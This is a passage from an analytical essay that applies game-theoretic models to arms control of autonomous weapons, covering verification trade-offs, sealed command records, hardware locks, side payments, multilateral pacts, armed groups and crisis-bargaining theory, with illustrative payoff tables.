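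In their theory, a deal works only if monitoring catches cheating often enough to deter the inspected state. Monitoring must also not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. In some cases no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

In the payoff model, suppose that δ is 0.9 and that inspection gives the inspecting state a lasting advantage e if the pact breaks down. Its payoffs from delegating alone and from mutual delegation both rise by e, so it keeps the pact only if δ is at least (2 + e)/4, and e can therefore be at most 1.6. For simplicity, the example leaves the inspected state's payoffs unchanged, so q must still be at least 0.11.

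| Type of inspection | Chance of catching cheating per round (q) | Inspector's advantage (e) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching from outside | 5% | 0 | The inspected state cheats |
| Checking records of disputed attacks | 20% | 1 | The pact holds |
| Reading all the control software | 60% | 2 | The inspecting state breaks the pact |

The probabilities and advantages are invented, but the last row describes a real worry. An enemy that read a drone's targeting software could learn which disguises would fool it.

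Coe and Vaynman support their theory with three cases that, by their count, cover almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it had no weapons programme to hide but feared the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to make sure Germany remained weaker. The most successful limits of that period covered only the largest warships, which spies could monitor. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

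The cases show that governments took the danger of inspection seriously. They are weaker evidence of motives, because a government that plans to cheat can also claim that inspectors threaten its security. Autonomous weapons are even harder to monitor because a software change is quick and invisible, whereas spies could see a battleship during the years it took to build.

Coe and Vaynman's model itself shows why speed matters. It covers a state that may try to arm and a rival that may detect the attempt. In simplified notation, a deal without inspections can hold if

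δ[s + t(1 − s)]V ≥ δsG − c.

Here s is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period, and t is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. V is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, G is the gain from becoming armed compared with being punished, and c is the cost of the attempt.

If δ = 0.9, s = 0.1, V = 3, G = 5 and c = 0.1, and the rival never detects an attempt, the left side is 0.27 and the right side is 0.35, so the deal fails. If the rival detects 30% of attempts, the left side rises to about 1 and the deal holds. If arming instead succeeds at once and costs nothing, so that s = 1 and c = 0, the left side is 2.7 and the right side is 4.5 for any value of t. The deal then fails even with perfect detection, because there is no unfinished attempt to detect.

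Applying Coe and Vaynman's model to a software setting goes beyond its intended use, since they assume that arming is slow. They also assume that everyone knows at once when a state has succeeded in arming, which is optimistic for a change in software. If a state can switch on autonomy within minutes, deterrence has to come from what its rival does afterward.

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 kinds of arms technology by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look exposes many other secrets when the technology is widely used.

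Technologies with both problems, including drones and cyber weapons, fall into what they call a "dead zone". States have failed to agree on limits for almost all of these technologies. Nuclear technology has only one of the problems. Its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, but it has few other uses, so states have been able to accept intensive inspections.

The comparison does not fit autonomous weapons exactly, because Vaynman and Volpe study the line between civilian and military uses, whereas remotely controlled and autonomous drones are both military. States therefore don't need to disguise a weapon as a civilian product, but detecting autonomy is no easier. The past failures also reflect only what states have accepted so far, when few had designed inspections for software.

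Politics affects verification too. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible. It also tries to explain why some agreements have intrusive verification and others very little. If the book is right, a technical solution that two governments reject today could become acceptable after one of them changes.

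### Sealed records of human commands

Altmann and Sauer suggest checking attacks afterwards instead of trying to inspect weapons beforehand. Each relevant weapon system would have a "glass box" to keep a secure record of what passed between the weapon and its operator. They draw on a design that Altmann published with Mark Gubrud in 2013, which would work roughly as follows:

- The state that owns the weapon stores the data from the moments before each attack, including the commands to select and engage the target.
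- The glass box stores the time of the command and a "hash" of the record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the data.
- If another state suspects an illegal attack, it can demand the record, which the accused state gives in encrypted form to an international organisation.
- The organisation checks the record against the hash and looks for a human command.

The design eases Coe and Vaynman's trade-off because the rival does not need to read the weapon's software, and the hash does not reveal the record's contents. The state has to open its files only when an attack is disputed. The box's own hardware and software would be public, so its designers call it a glass box.

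However, a hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since the box sealed it. A state could have a computer at the ground station send the "human" command, and the record would still pass the check. A real operator who approved every target within a second would leave the same record as one who had thought about each target. A state could also keep some weapons without boxes and use them where nobody would recover the wreckage.

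The process is also slow, because someone has to suspect a particular attack, demand the record and wait for the answer, perhaps in the middle of a war. If this takes four rounds, restraint requires a δ of 0.84. An accused state might also refuse, saying that the record would reveal what its sensors can see. Accepting every refusal would let violators withhold their records, but treating every refusal as guilt would punish some honest states.

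Sealed records may be more useful for clearing states that are falsely accused than for exposing violations. At a δ of 0.9, a false-alarm rate of 10% means that a rival has to catch 31% of violations. If records settled half of those false alarms, the figure would fall to 21%. This benefit also depends on making the records hard to forge, because a record that a cheat could easily fake would not clear anyone.

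### Locks, chips and cruder bans

Continuous monitoring could raise an alarm whenever a weapon's software changed after an inspection. Scharre and Lamberth mention it as a possible future method, along with techniques that check how a program behaves without revealing private information about it. But armed forces update software for many legitimate reasons, and those updates would also trigger alarms. A weapon that kept reporting to outsiders might also give away its position. In wartime, jamming could cut off the reports, and the rival could not be sure who was responsible.

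Scharre and Lamberth also suggest building functions into hardware. A weapon might have a firing circuit that stays open until it receives a coded command from an operator. Changing the software would not bypass the circuit, so breakout would take as long as replacing it across the whole force. A state with spare parts in a warehouse might still do this in days, and a computer could also send the coded command in the operator's place. Jamming could block the command, disabling the weapon in the conditions where autonomy is most useful.

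Such a lock would be a modest example of what Patell and Guest, writing about far more powerful AI, call a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes breaking a promise difficult or impossible. Unlike an inspection, which lets a rival see what a state is doing now, a lock limits what the state's next government can do quickly.

Controls on computer chips look less promising. Scharre and Lamberth explain that they could help if the forbidden weapons needed specialised chips that only a few factories made. But the Harpy dates from the early 1990s, and Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that a state could already make a remotely controlled drone fire on its own in response to a simple pattern. Chip controls might slow the development of the most capable swarms, but would do little to stop cruder weapons.

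States could instead regulate behaviour that others can see. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of rules for how autonomous naval vessels should act near other ships. A rival could detect a violation by radar without knowing anything about the software. An update could still change the behaviour overnight, and the rules would not cover decisions that outsiders never see, such as how an army compiled its target list.

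The bluntest option is to ban a whole class of weapon, whether or not a human controls it. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones. Cold War treaties likewise limited whole classes of missile, because checking which ones carried nuclear warheads would have been harder.

Such a ban takes away useful weapons that nobody objected to. Suppose this lowers R, each state's payoff per round of mutual restraint, from 0 to −1. If the rival can spot a violation within one round, restraint requires a δ of at least 0.75. A narrower pact that leaves R at 0 but takes four rounds to enforce requires 0.84. The broader ban can therefore be more stable, as long as the weapons are large enough to see and states do not value them too highly. Small drones meet neither condition after the war in Ukraine. Large armed submersibles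 or long-range uncrewed bombers might meet both while few states depend on them.

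## What changes when states are unequal or armed groups are involved?

In the games so far, both players have the same payoffs. Real rivals can differ greatly in population, industry and allies, and some users of autonomous weapons are not states. Some states also rely on drones far more than others, and a ban on a class of weapons does the most harm to the states that rely on those weapons.

The next table starts from the stag hunt with an accident cost of 5 and changes the parts most likely to differ for each actor. The numbers are again illustrative.

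| Actor | Change | T | R | P | S | Its own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading power with a much weaker rival | l from 6 to 4 | −1 | 0 | −5 | −4 | Restraint is dominant |
| State short of soldiers | m from 1 to 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 | −6 | Deadlock |
| Weaker power facing a larger army | g from 3 to 6, l from 6 to 10 | 2 | 0 | −5 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Armed group | a from 5 to 0, x from 1 to 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −6 | Deadlock |

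The leading power loses less by restraining alone because it can be slower in some fights and still win with its aircraft, ships and missiles. Against a rival of similar strength, this loss, l, could be as large as before. A leading power also has uses for delegation. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* suggests that uncrewed vessels could extend the US Navy's reach in contested waters without putting more sailors at risk. If delegation made such vessels much more useful and raised m above 2, the leading power in the table would delegate regardless of what its rival did.

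### Does a shortage of soldiers require delegation?

In October 2026 some Ukrainian units were at half strength, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine faces a shortage of troops to relieve tired fighters* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister at the time, had said in March that about 2 million men were evading service and about 200,000 soldiers had deserted or left their units without permission. Ukraine has about 39 million people and Russia 143 million.

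Machines already do some of the work of the soldiers Ukraine lacks. Its ground robots carried out 25,143 supply and evacuation missions in August 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to official figures in *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026). One Ukrainian army corps aims to replace about a third of its front-line troops with uncrewed systems by the end of 2026. But *Unmanned frontline* (Mint) notes that robots still have trouble getting around and that factories cannot make enough of them to replace the infantry.

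A state can replace soldiers with robots without letting the robots select targets. A robot that carries ammunition or a wounded soldier has no targets to select, and a human operator can select targets for an armed robot. The benefit m includes only what a state saves by removing the human decision, after it has replaced as many soldiers as it can with machines under human control.

Most of that saving is operators' time. Suppose an operator needs 20 minutes to fly a drone to its target and attack, and spends two of them choosing the target. Software that does the flying saves 18 minutes, so one operator can run ten attacks in the time of one. Letting the software choose the target too saves only the other two minutes. Those two minutes could still matter if targets appear faster than people can judge them, or if few people are qualified to judge. A Ukrainian deputy commander told the Associated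 Press that troops "who know how to think" were in short supply.

South Korea has a similar problem in peacetime. Its active forces shrank from about 560,000 in 2019 to about 450,000 in mid-2025, according to *Usuwają tysiące żołnierzy z granicy. Ich miejsce zajmą maszyny* (2026) on the Polish technology site Spider's Web. The South Korean journalist 송 reports in *병역자원 33만→12만* (2026) that the country had 332,000 men aged 20 in 2019 and that the defence ministry expects about 120,000 in 2043. The government plans to make about 110,000 drones by 2029 and to introduce AI-controlled swarms, according to HotNews.ro's *500.000 de „războinici ai dronelor”*.

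South Korea wants to cut the number of soldiers guarding its border with North Korea from about 22,000 to 6,000 by around 2040. Cameras, sensors and drones would keep watch, but people would still make the most important decisions, so South Korea could make this cut and still practise restraint on autonomous weapons.

False alarms could make this harder. Spider's Web warns that the system might mistake animals for people and work less well in rain or fog. Frequent alarms would overload 6,000 guards and tempt the army to let software respond. But software that mistakes animals for soldiers also has a high accident cost. Since T and P depend on the difference between m and a, the temptation may not change if both rise.

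South Korea's plans for attack leave more room to delegate decisions to machines. *Robots first, soldiers follow* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes an exercise in October 2026 in which drones and uncrewed vehicles went ahead of the troops to look for threats. The army wants to expose fewer soldiers to danger, but it is unclear who would approve an attack by such machines.

A shortage of recruits can be predicted decades ahead, unlike most changes in military technology. If m rises from 1 as the army shrinks, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when m reaches 2 and deadlock when it reaches 6. A government that expects this has a reason to negotiate early, but its rival can read the same population forecasts and may doubt that the restraint will last.

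### Does jamming require delegation?

Jamming gives a state another reason to want autonomy, because a remotely piloted drone is useless without its radio link. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army would then need fewer than two drones per successful attack, instead of five to ten. In March 2025, Breaking Defense reported that only about 0.5% of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI for CSIS, estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought that year.

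Armed forces can get most of this gain without letting the weapon choose the target. Ukrainian drones lock on to a target and fly the last few hundred metres by themselves, as the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* explains, but an operator has usually chosen the target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons from the war for a Ukrainian regiment, says that all the systems in use largely keep a human in the loop, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. A pact should therefore define restraint as having a human choose the target. Requiring an unbroken radio link would take away a large benefit from the states that face the most jamming.

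Locking on does not help if the link fails before the operator has seen the target. The drone can then turn back, fly to fixed coordinates or look for a target itself. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes the last option, in which an operator guides the drone to an area and delegates finding and identifying a target to the drone. He still expects armies to keep operators for years, because an error during a 200 km flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

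How much a state gives up by restraining depends on how often jamming cuts the link before the operator can choose a target. If this happens in one attack out of ten, the state loses at most a tenth of its attacks by restraining. If it happens in six out of ten, the state could lose most of them. A state whose enemy has powerful long-range jammers therefore has a larger g and l.

### Do weaker states lose most from an unrestricted contest?

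A weaker state may gain from delegating first, then lose that gain when its stronger rival follows. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes Russia's existing work on autonomous drones. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser, says that jamming over Kyiv stops Shahed drones guided by satellite or radio but not autonomous ones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. This shows that Russia can also use autonomy to overcome jamming, but it does not prove that software chose the drones' targets, because "autonomous" here refers to how they navigate.

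If the weaker power in the table holds a lead for a share λ of the contest, its average payoff is 2λ − 5(1 − λ), or 7λ − 5. Delegating first beats mutual restraint only if the lead lasts for more than about 71% of the contest. Altmann and Sauer expect less advanced states to be able to make crude autonomous weapons, but a larger state can copy the software and build more drones to run it.

Small states may also depend on others for the technology. The Belfer Center points out that training an advanced AI model is too expensive for many of them and that export controls restrict the chips they would need. They can license models from private companies instead, but a company might end the licence, or its government might force it to.

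This is a good argument for a state with little industry and few allies. It is less convincing for a country like Ukraine, because mutual restraint also favours the side with more people. Russia has about 3.7 times as many people as Ukraine. If machines did more of the fighting, the outcome would depend more on factories and money. Ukraine would then be better off if, with its allies' help, it could keep Russia's advantage in building machines below 3.7 to 1.

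The stronger side may also keep humans in control even when the weaker side delegates. If the leading power and the weaker power in the table face each other, the weaker one delegates and gets 2. The leading power gets −4 by keeping humans in control and −5 by delegating too, so it accepts the disadvantage. Russia's programme suggests that this is not happening in the war in Ukraine.

Even a weaker state that would lose badly in an unrestricted contest has no reason to hold back alone. If its rival delegates, it gets a payoff of −5 by delegating too and −10 by holding back. But because it fears the contest, it has a reason to want an enforceable pact.

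### Paying a state to restrain

Such a pact is harder to reach if one side prefers the contest. Suppose state A has the stag-hunt numbers, with a = 5 and m = 1, while state B has the same numbers except that it is short of soldiers, so its m is 7. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −6, 5 |
| **A delegates** | −1, −6 | −5, 1 |

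B delegates regardless of what A does. A would like to show restraint, but it knows that B will delegate, so it delegates too and gets −5 instead of −6. More trust would not help, because A is right about what B will do.

Moving from mutual delegation to mutual restraint would gain A 5 and cost B 1. If A could make an enforceable payment to B worth between 1 and 5, both would be better off. With a payment of 3, for example, A would end up with −3 instead of −5, and B with 3 instead of 1. (This assumes that the payment is worth as much to B as it costs A.)

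The payment could be money, trade or technology. Aid that makes up for B's shortage of soldiers would do more, because it would reduce B's wish to delegate. Border sensors, radio links that resist jamming and drones under human control could lower m. If they lowered it from 7 to below 2, B would be in a stag hunt. A may not want to arm its rival, but B's allies could supply the equipment. A could also move troops away from the border so that B needed fewer guards, and B could check those troop movements more easily than it could check A's software.

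A security guarantee from an ally helps only if it has the same effect. A promise that only limits B's losses when B restrains alone lowers l, but B would still get 5 by delegating alone and 1 if A delegated too. An ally that stationed soldiers in B would also lower m.

B would still be tempted to cheat. If A pays in advance, B can keep the money, delegate while A restrains, and gain another 5. If A pays only after verifying B's compliance, A is tempted to withhold the money. Suppose the arrangement repeats every round, each side sees a breach within that round, and any breach ends the pact for good. The next table gives the lowest δ at which each state keeps its side of the bargain.

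| Payment per round | B, if A pays in advance | B, if A pays afterwards | A, if it pays afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

If A pays B afterwards, the best payment is about 2.8, at which both states need a δ of at least 0.56. A larger payment makes B more reliable but gives A more to gain by withholding it. A third party could ease this problem by holding the money until inspectors had reported, but it would need a reliable way to tell whether B had delegated.

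Offering payment also gives states a reason to exaggerate their need for autonomous weapons. If B's true m were 5, mutual delegation would give it −1, so it would want a pact even without payment, but it could still claim that m was 7. A might prefer to threaten B instead, but the threat would work only if B believed it.

### When a third state stays out

A pact between two states may also depend on a third. In *Multilateral Arms Races*, Zagare (2021) extends the prisoner's dilemma to three states that can each arm or hold back. In his example, a state that holds back loses 1 unit and creates 2 units of benefit, such as lower tension and less risk of war. The three states share this benefit equally, so the state gets back only 2/3 of a unit from its own restraint. The next table applies his payoffs to delegation.

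| States that restrain | Payoff to each state that restrains | Payoff to each state that delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

Whatever the other two do, a state gains 1/3 by delegating. If all three do so, each gets 0 instead of 1.

Two states can nevertheless gain by restraining without the third, since each then gets 1/3 instead of 0. More generally, let N be the number of states, k the number that restrain, and r the benefit that each of them creates for every unit of cost. Each restraining state gets rk/N − 1, so the group gains if

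k > N/r.

With three states and r at 2, k must be above 1.5, so two restraining states are enough. With ten states and the same r, six are needed. If r is below 1.5, two of three states cannot gain by restraining without the third. If r is larger than N, each state does best to restrain whatever the others do, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

Even when it meets this condition, the pair is unstable, because either member could raise its payoff from 1/3 to 2/3 by leaving. The two would still have to monitor and punish each other. Zagare suggests that a shared threat might keep them together for a while, or that one very large state might gain enough to take on most of the burden.

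The pair could then pay the third state to join. It gets 4/3 by staying out. If it joins, each state gets 1 before any payment. If the pair each give it 1/3, it gets 5/3 and they keep 2/3 each. All three do better than before, though the new member could still take the money and cheat.

Zagare sees a similar process in the naval talks of the 1920s. At Washington in 1921, the United States and Britain agreed on a plan to limit American, British and Japanese battleship tonnage to a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan wanted 10:10:7 but accepted the lower figure after the other two let it keep the new battleship *Mutsu* and promised not to fortify some of their Pacific bases. In 1927 the United States and Britain could not agree with each other on limits for smaller ships, so there was no pair for Japan to join. The Washington concessions secured Japan's consent for about a decade. In 1934 it gave notice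 that it would leave the naval treaties, and they expired two years later.

His model may make a partial pact look too easy, because it treats the benefits of restraint as shared and leaves out the threat an outsider poses to each member. If the third state's autonomous weapons reduce each restraining state's payoff by more than an extra 1/3, the pair does better to delegate. The United States left a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. American officials cited Russian violations, but Zagare argues that the main reason was China, which the treaty did not bind. A pact on autonomous weapons that left out a major military power could fail in the same way.

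### Armed groups

Armed groups are outsiders that a pact cannot bind or easily buy off. Altmann and Sauer noted in 2017 that Hamas, Hizbullah and the Islamic State had already used armed drones. They thought such groups could make small drones autonomous or buy them on the black market. A "quick and dirty approach" would be enough, since the groups do not have to meet an army's standards for reliability or legal compliance. Anews reported that, before the Geneva conference in November 2026, the UN human rights office warned that unless states banned weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could obtain them more easily.

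A state's threat to retaliate with its own autonomous weapons is weak against a group that is already fighting for its survival. If the state would attack the group either way, the group loses little more when the state's drones choose their own targets. A group that governs territory or wants international recognition has more to lose, and its payoffs may be closer to a state's.

Autonomous attacks by armed groups do not by themselves prevent restraint between states. If the attacks lower a state's payoff by 2 whatever it and its rival do, the order of T, R, P and S stays the same. The state can respond with police work, human-controlled drones and raids on workshops. It can also defend against incoming drones with automatic systems, which a pact would probably exempt. These systems would matter more than before, because radio jamming does not stop a drone that needs no radio link.

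Restraint is at risk if delegation works much better against the group than these other methods. In the stag hunt, an extra benefit above 1 would raise m above 2 and make the game a prisoner's dilemma. But armed groups often hide among civilians, where software is likely to make more mistakes. If delegation added a benefit of 3 but extra accidents subtracted 2.5, T would rise only from −1 to −0.5. The game would still be a stag hunt, but a state would need to be 75% sure of its rival's restraint instead of 50%.

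A runaway battle between swarms can happen only if both sides have autonomous weapons, so governments may see little danger in delegating decisions to these weapons when fighting an armed group that has none. Two rival states might even agree to allow this use. It would leave both with tested software and trained crews, which either could use against the other within minutes.

Armed groups can also make it harder for states to tell who broke the pact. A state might secretly give a group autonomous drones, or its rival might wrongly suspect it of doing so. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ at 0.9, if a state wrongly blamed its rival for such attacks in 5% of rounds, the share of violations it must catch to deter them would rise from 11% to 21%. A pact should therefore hold each state responsible for the weapons and software it supplies, and give it time to show that an attack was not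 its own.

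## What do models of crisis bargaining add?

A state can gain from autonomous weapons without using them, by threatening a neighbour that has no good way to counter them. The two-by-two games leave out such threats, the territory or policy in dispute, and the way each side hides how far it would go to get what it wants. In these games delegation is also all or nothing, although a state can delegate some decisions and keep others. In models of crisis bargaining, a challenger makes a demand and backs it with a threat, and the target decides whether to give in.

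### When is a threat real?

Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, use a short condition for whether a challenger would carry out its threat. Let p be its chance of winning a war, v the value it puts on the prize and c what the war would cost it. It would fight if

pv − c > 0.

The target would fight if (1 − p)v − c > 0, with its own values of v and c.

Suppose p is 0.5 and v is 10. If c is 6, the challenger would lose 1 on average by fighting, so its threat is a bluff. If autonomous weapons cut c to 3, the challenger would gain 2 on average, so its threat is real even though its chance of winning hasn't changed.

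A real threat need not lead to war, because the target can offer a settlement. A challenger that expects 2 from a war should accept a fifth of the prize. But the target cannot see the challenger's costs, and a challenger whose cost c is 6 has an incentive to claim that it is 3.

Suppose the prize is also worth 10 to the target, and a war would do the target 11 units of harm. If it offers a fifth of the prize, it keeps 8. If it refuses, it keeps 10 when the threat is a bluff and gets 5 − 11 = −6 when the threat is real. It should refuse if it thinks the chance of a real threat is below 1/8. If a war would do it only 3 units of harm, it should refuse whenever that chance is below 1/4. When war does less harm to both sides, challengers are thus readier to threaten and targets are readier to risk refusing. The resulting wars come from hidden information, whereas the first-strike wars described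 earlier can happen even when both sides know all the numbers.

### Threats against weak and strong opponents

Sterbenz and Trager study a challenger that has autonomous weapons and a target that does not. In the usual theory, a threat is convincing if making it involves a loss or risk that a bluffer would not accept. A state can spend money on mobilising its forces, or publicly stake its reputation so that backing down would damage it. A "tripwire" force does some of both. It is a small body of troops near the border, too weak to win a battle, whose deaths would draw their country into the war.

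The more a war would cost the challenger, the more the signal must cost to deter bluffing. If the challenger's chance of winning, p, is 0.5 and its cost of war, c, is 6, it fights only for a prize worth more than 12 to it. If the target gives in to anyone who sends the signal, the signal must cost at least 12 to deter every bluffer. When c falls to 3, both figures fall to 6.

The next table compares two disputes in which autonomous weapons save the challenger 3 units. The target believes the prize's value to the challenger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 units in the first dispute and from 0 to 100 in the second.

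| Target | Challenger's cost of war | Smallest prize it would fight for | Chance that its threat is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, before | 6 | 12 | 40% |
| Weak, after | 3 | 6 | 70% |
| Strong, before | 30 | 60 | 40% |
| Strong, after | 27 | 54 | 46% |

Suppose the challenger demands the whole prize. The target for which war would cost 11 gives in if it thinks the threat is more than about 63% likely to be real. It therefore resists before the challenger has autonomous weapons and gives in afterwards, even if the challenger sends no signal. A strong target that values the prize at 50 and would lose 30 in a war gives in only if it thinks the threat is more than 91% likely to be real, so it resists both before and after unless the challenger sends a costly signal.

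This is the main result of Sterbenz and Trager. Against a strong opponent, most of c is the damage the enemy can do to the home country, and autonomous weapons do little to reduce it. Between two nuclear powers, sending drones to the border would prove almost nothing about a government's willingness to fight a nuclear war. Tripwire forces would still be useful, and risking soldiers' lives might become an even stronger signal as fewer operations require it.

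Some of the older signals strong states use to show resolve may become less useful against weak states. Autonomous weapons lower the cost of sending force abroad, so sending it is weaker evidence of resolve. Suppose a signal must cost at least 6 to deter every bluffer. If the cost of mobilisation falls from 12 to 2, mobilising no longer rules out a bluff. Private diplomacy has a similar weakness, because a demand is convincing partly when making it carries a risk, such as provoking a hostile coalition, and an overwhelmingly powerful state risks little.

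Sterbenz and Trager expect such states to rely more on their reputations, which can make war more likely. A challenger whose pv − c is −1 would normally back down if the target refused, but it would fight if backing down damaged its reputation by more than 1. The target also has a reputation to protect. Strong states may also start disputes they used to ignore. In the table, a prize worth between 6 and 12 becomes worth fighting for once c falls to 3.

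The argument assumes that the challenger can limit the war to forces it can readily accept losing, and that a weak target cannot do it much damage. Most of the evidence concerns remotely piloted drones. Sterbenz and Trager report that the United States lost 10% of its aerial personnel in Vietnam but no pilots in 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015. Those drones kept their pilots out of danger, but people still chose the targets, so the comparison does not show how much further a state would reduce its losses by letting the weapons choose them.

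### Delegation by degrees

Weapons are usually divided into those with a human in, on or out of the loop, a division Leys traces to Human Rights Watch. The next table compares these three degrees of delegation with a force of soldiers and crewed aircraft, with p still at 0.5 and v at 10. The costs are again illustrative.

| Force | Cost of fighting | Cost of added accidents | Total c | pv − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
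| Soldiers and crewed aircraft | 6 | 0 | 6 | −1 |
| Drones, with an operator choosing each target | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Autonomous weapons that an operator can stop | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Autonomous weapons that nobody can stop | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Remotely operated drones are enough to turn this state's bluff into a real threat. Supervised autonomy reduces its losses from fighting a little further, but moving to full autonomy would add more losses from accidents than it would prevent in fighting. A pact that required an operator to choose each target would raise the state's c from 3.5 to 4, a much smaller increase than if it gave up drones altogether.

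Jamming could change the order. If it raised the cost of fighting with remotely operated drones from 4 to 5.5, pv − c would be −0.5 and the threat would be a bluff again. Sterbenz and Trager expect weapons to become more autonomous as opponents get better at cutting their communications.

The degree of human control also matters in longer competitions. In a simulated arms race from the Dutch research organisation TNO (2023), as in Wilmes's, the stronger nation can lose by requiring "too much" human control. A standard could therefore be strict without causing defeat, but the nations are fictitious, so the model cannot show where the limit lies for real armed forces.

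### Does cheap force look weak?

Other scholars think machines make threats less convincing. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) argues that a state shows its resolve by what it is willing to lose, so sending only machines shows little. He expects conflicts to become more frequent but less decisive when states have less to lose by fighting, because each side learns less about the other's resolve and the weaker one has a reason to hold out.

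In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) describes the same problem from the target's side. The target cannot tell whether its opponent uses machines because they work well or because it fears casualties. The target may then attack civilians to find out, and Lindsay cites evidence that militants under drone attack tend to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians. He also notes that many military uses of AI depend on secrecy. A state cannot easily make threats with a weapon that its opponent could counter after learning about it.

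These arguments and Sterbenz and Trager's can both be right, because they concern different threats. Suppose a challenger can bomb a target with drones at a cost of 3, but would need a ground war costing 20 to take the prize if the target held out. If pv is 5, the threat to invade is a bluff, even if the threat to bomb is real. A target that can endure the bombing should refuse. Threats of drone strikes are therefore most useful when the target would rather meet the demand than suffer a few strikes.

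The drop in c may not last. Lindsay points out that both sides in Ukraine have used drones to wage a costly war of attrition. His earlier article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, adds that automation tends to create new work for people and that opponents adapt to new weapons. A state that expected c to fall to 3 might soon see it return to nearly 6.

Zegart (2018), however, argues in *Cheap fights, credible threats* that drones can show resolve in ways the older theory missed, because a state can keep them flying for a long time and punish with precision. She surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that costly signals were less credible than scholars had assumed. If governments think as those officers do, the gap in credibility between cheap and costly signals is smaller than the model implies, though people may respond differently to a real threat than they do in a survey.

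### A war over a third country

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a doctoral dissertation submitted in August 2023 and published in July 2026, studies a confrontation between two major powers over a third country. In its game-theoretic model, autonomous weapons might make war more likely by improving a state's prospects of success, reducing the economic cost of war or increasing the political benefits of fighting.

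These correspond roughly to a higher p, a lower c and a higher v in the condition for a real threat. When p = 0.5, v = 10 and c = 6, the threat is a bluff, but any one of these changes can make it real. Raising p to 0.65, lowering c to 4.5 or raising v to 13 changes pv − c from −1 to 0.5. The dissertation treats none of the three effects as certain, but concludes that each would give America's competitors slightly more incentive to use force.

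The dissertation also tested whether robots would affect Russian public support for a military intervention. In its scenario, robots had no significant effect, and moral arguments had the most influence. The study could have missed a small effect, and people might react differently to another war. American evidence is less clear-cut. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, by Walsh and Schulzke, found that drones had "important but nuanced effects" on Americans' support.

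The Russian result is useful partly because, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026), experiments on this subject have relied almost entirely on American respondents. Many also used terrorists as the target, which may have inflated approval. But leaders can expect to lose less in a war even if public opinion does not change. RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* reports that the Russian military wants uncrewed systems to replace soldiers, and that its leaders might accept fully autonomous ones if they become feasible.

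### Can cheaper defence deter?

Lower costs of war also help a state that wants to protect others. Suppose a challenger values a third country at 10, while a protector values its independence at 8. The third country cannot defend itself, and the challenger and protector each have an even chance of winning a war. The protector's expected gain from fighting is 4 (half of 8) before costs, so it would fight at a cost of 3 but not at a cost of 6.

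| | Protector's cost is 6 | Protector's cost is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Challenger's cost is 6** | The challenger takes the country unopposed | The challenger is deterred |
| **Challenger's cost is 3** | The challenger takes the country unopposed | War |

If only the protector can fight at a lower cost, there is peace. If both sides can, the protector's promise and the challenger's threat are both credible, and they fight unless they can agree on a settlement. A pact that kept both costs at 6 would prevent war, but the third country would lose its independence, so a protector might reject the pact for defensive reasons. It would have less reason to do so if it could reduce its costs with remotely operated drones, or make its promise credible by stationing troops in the third country.

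Improving the protector's chance of winning works better in this example than reducing its costs. If that chance rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the protector would fight even at a cost of 6, because it would expect a payoff of 6.4 − 6 = 0.4. The challenger would expect 2 − 3 = −1 from a war even with cheap weapons, so it stays out. The RAND dissertation similarly recommends that the United States concentrate more on improving its prospects of success and lowering the cost of mobilisation than on lowering the cost of fighting. Better short-range defences could raise the protector's chance of winning without helping it to attack, and a pact would probably exempt many of them.

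### Why a state might refuse a pact

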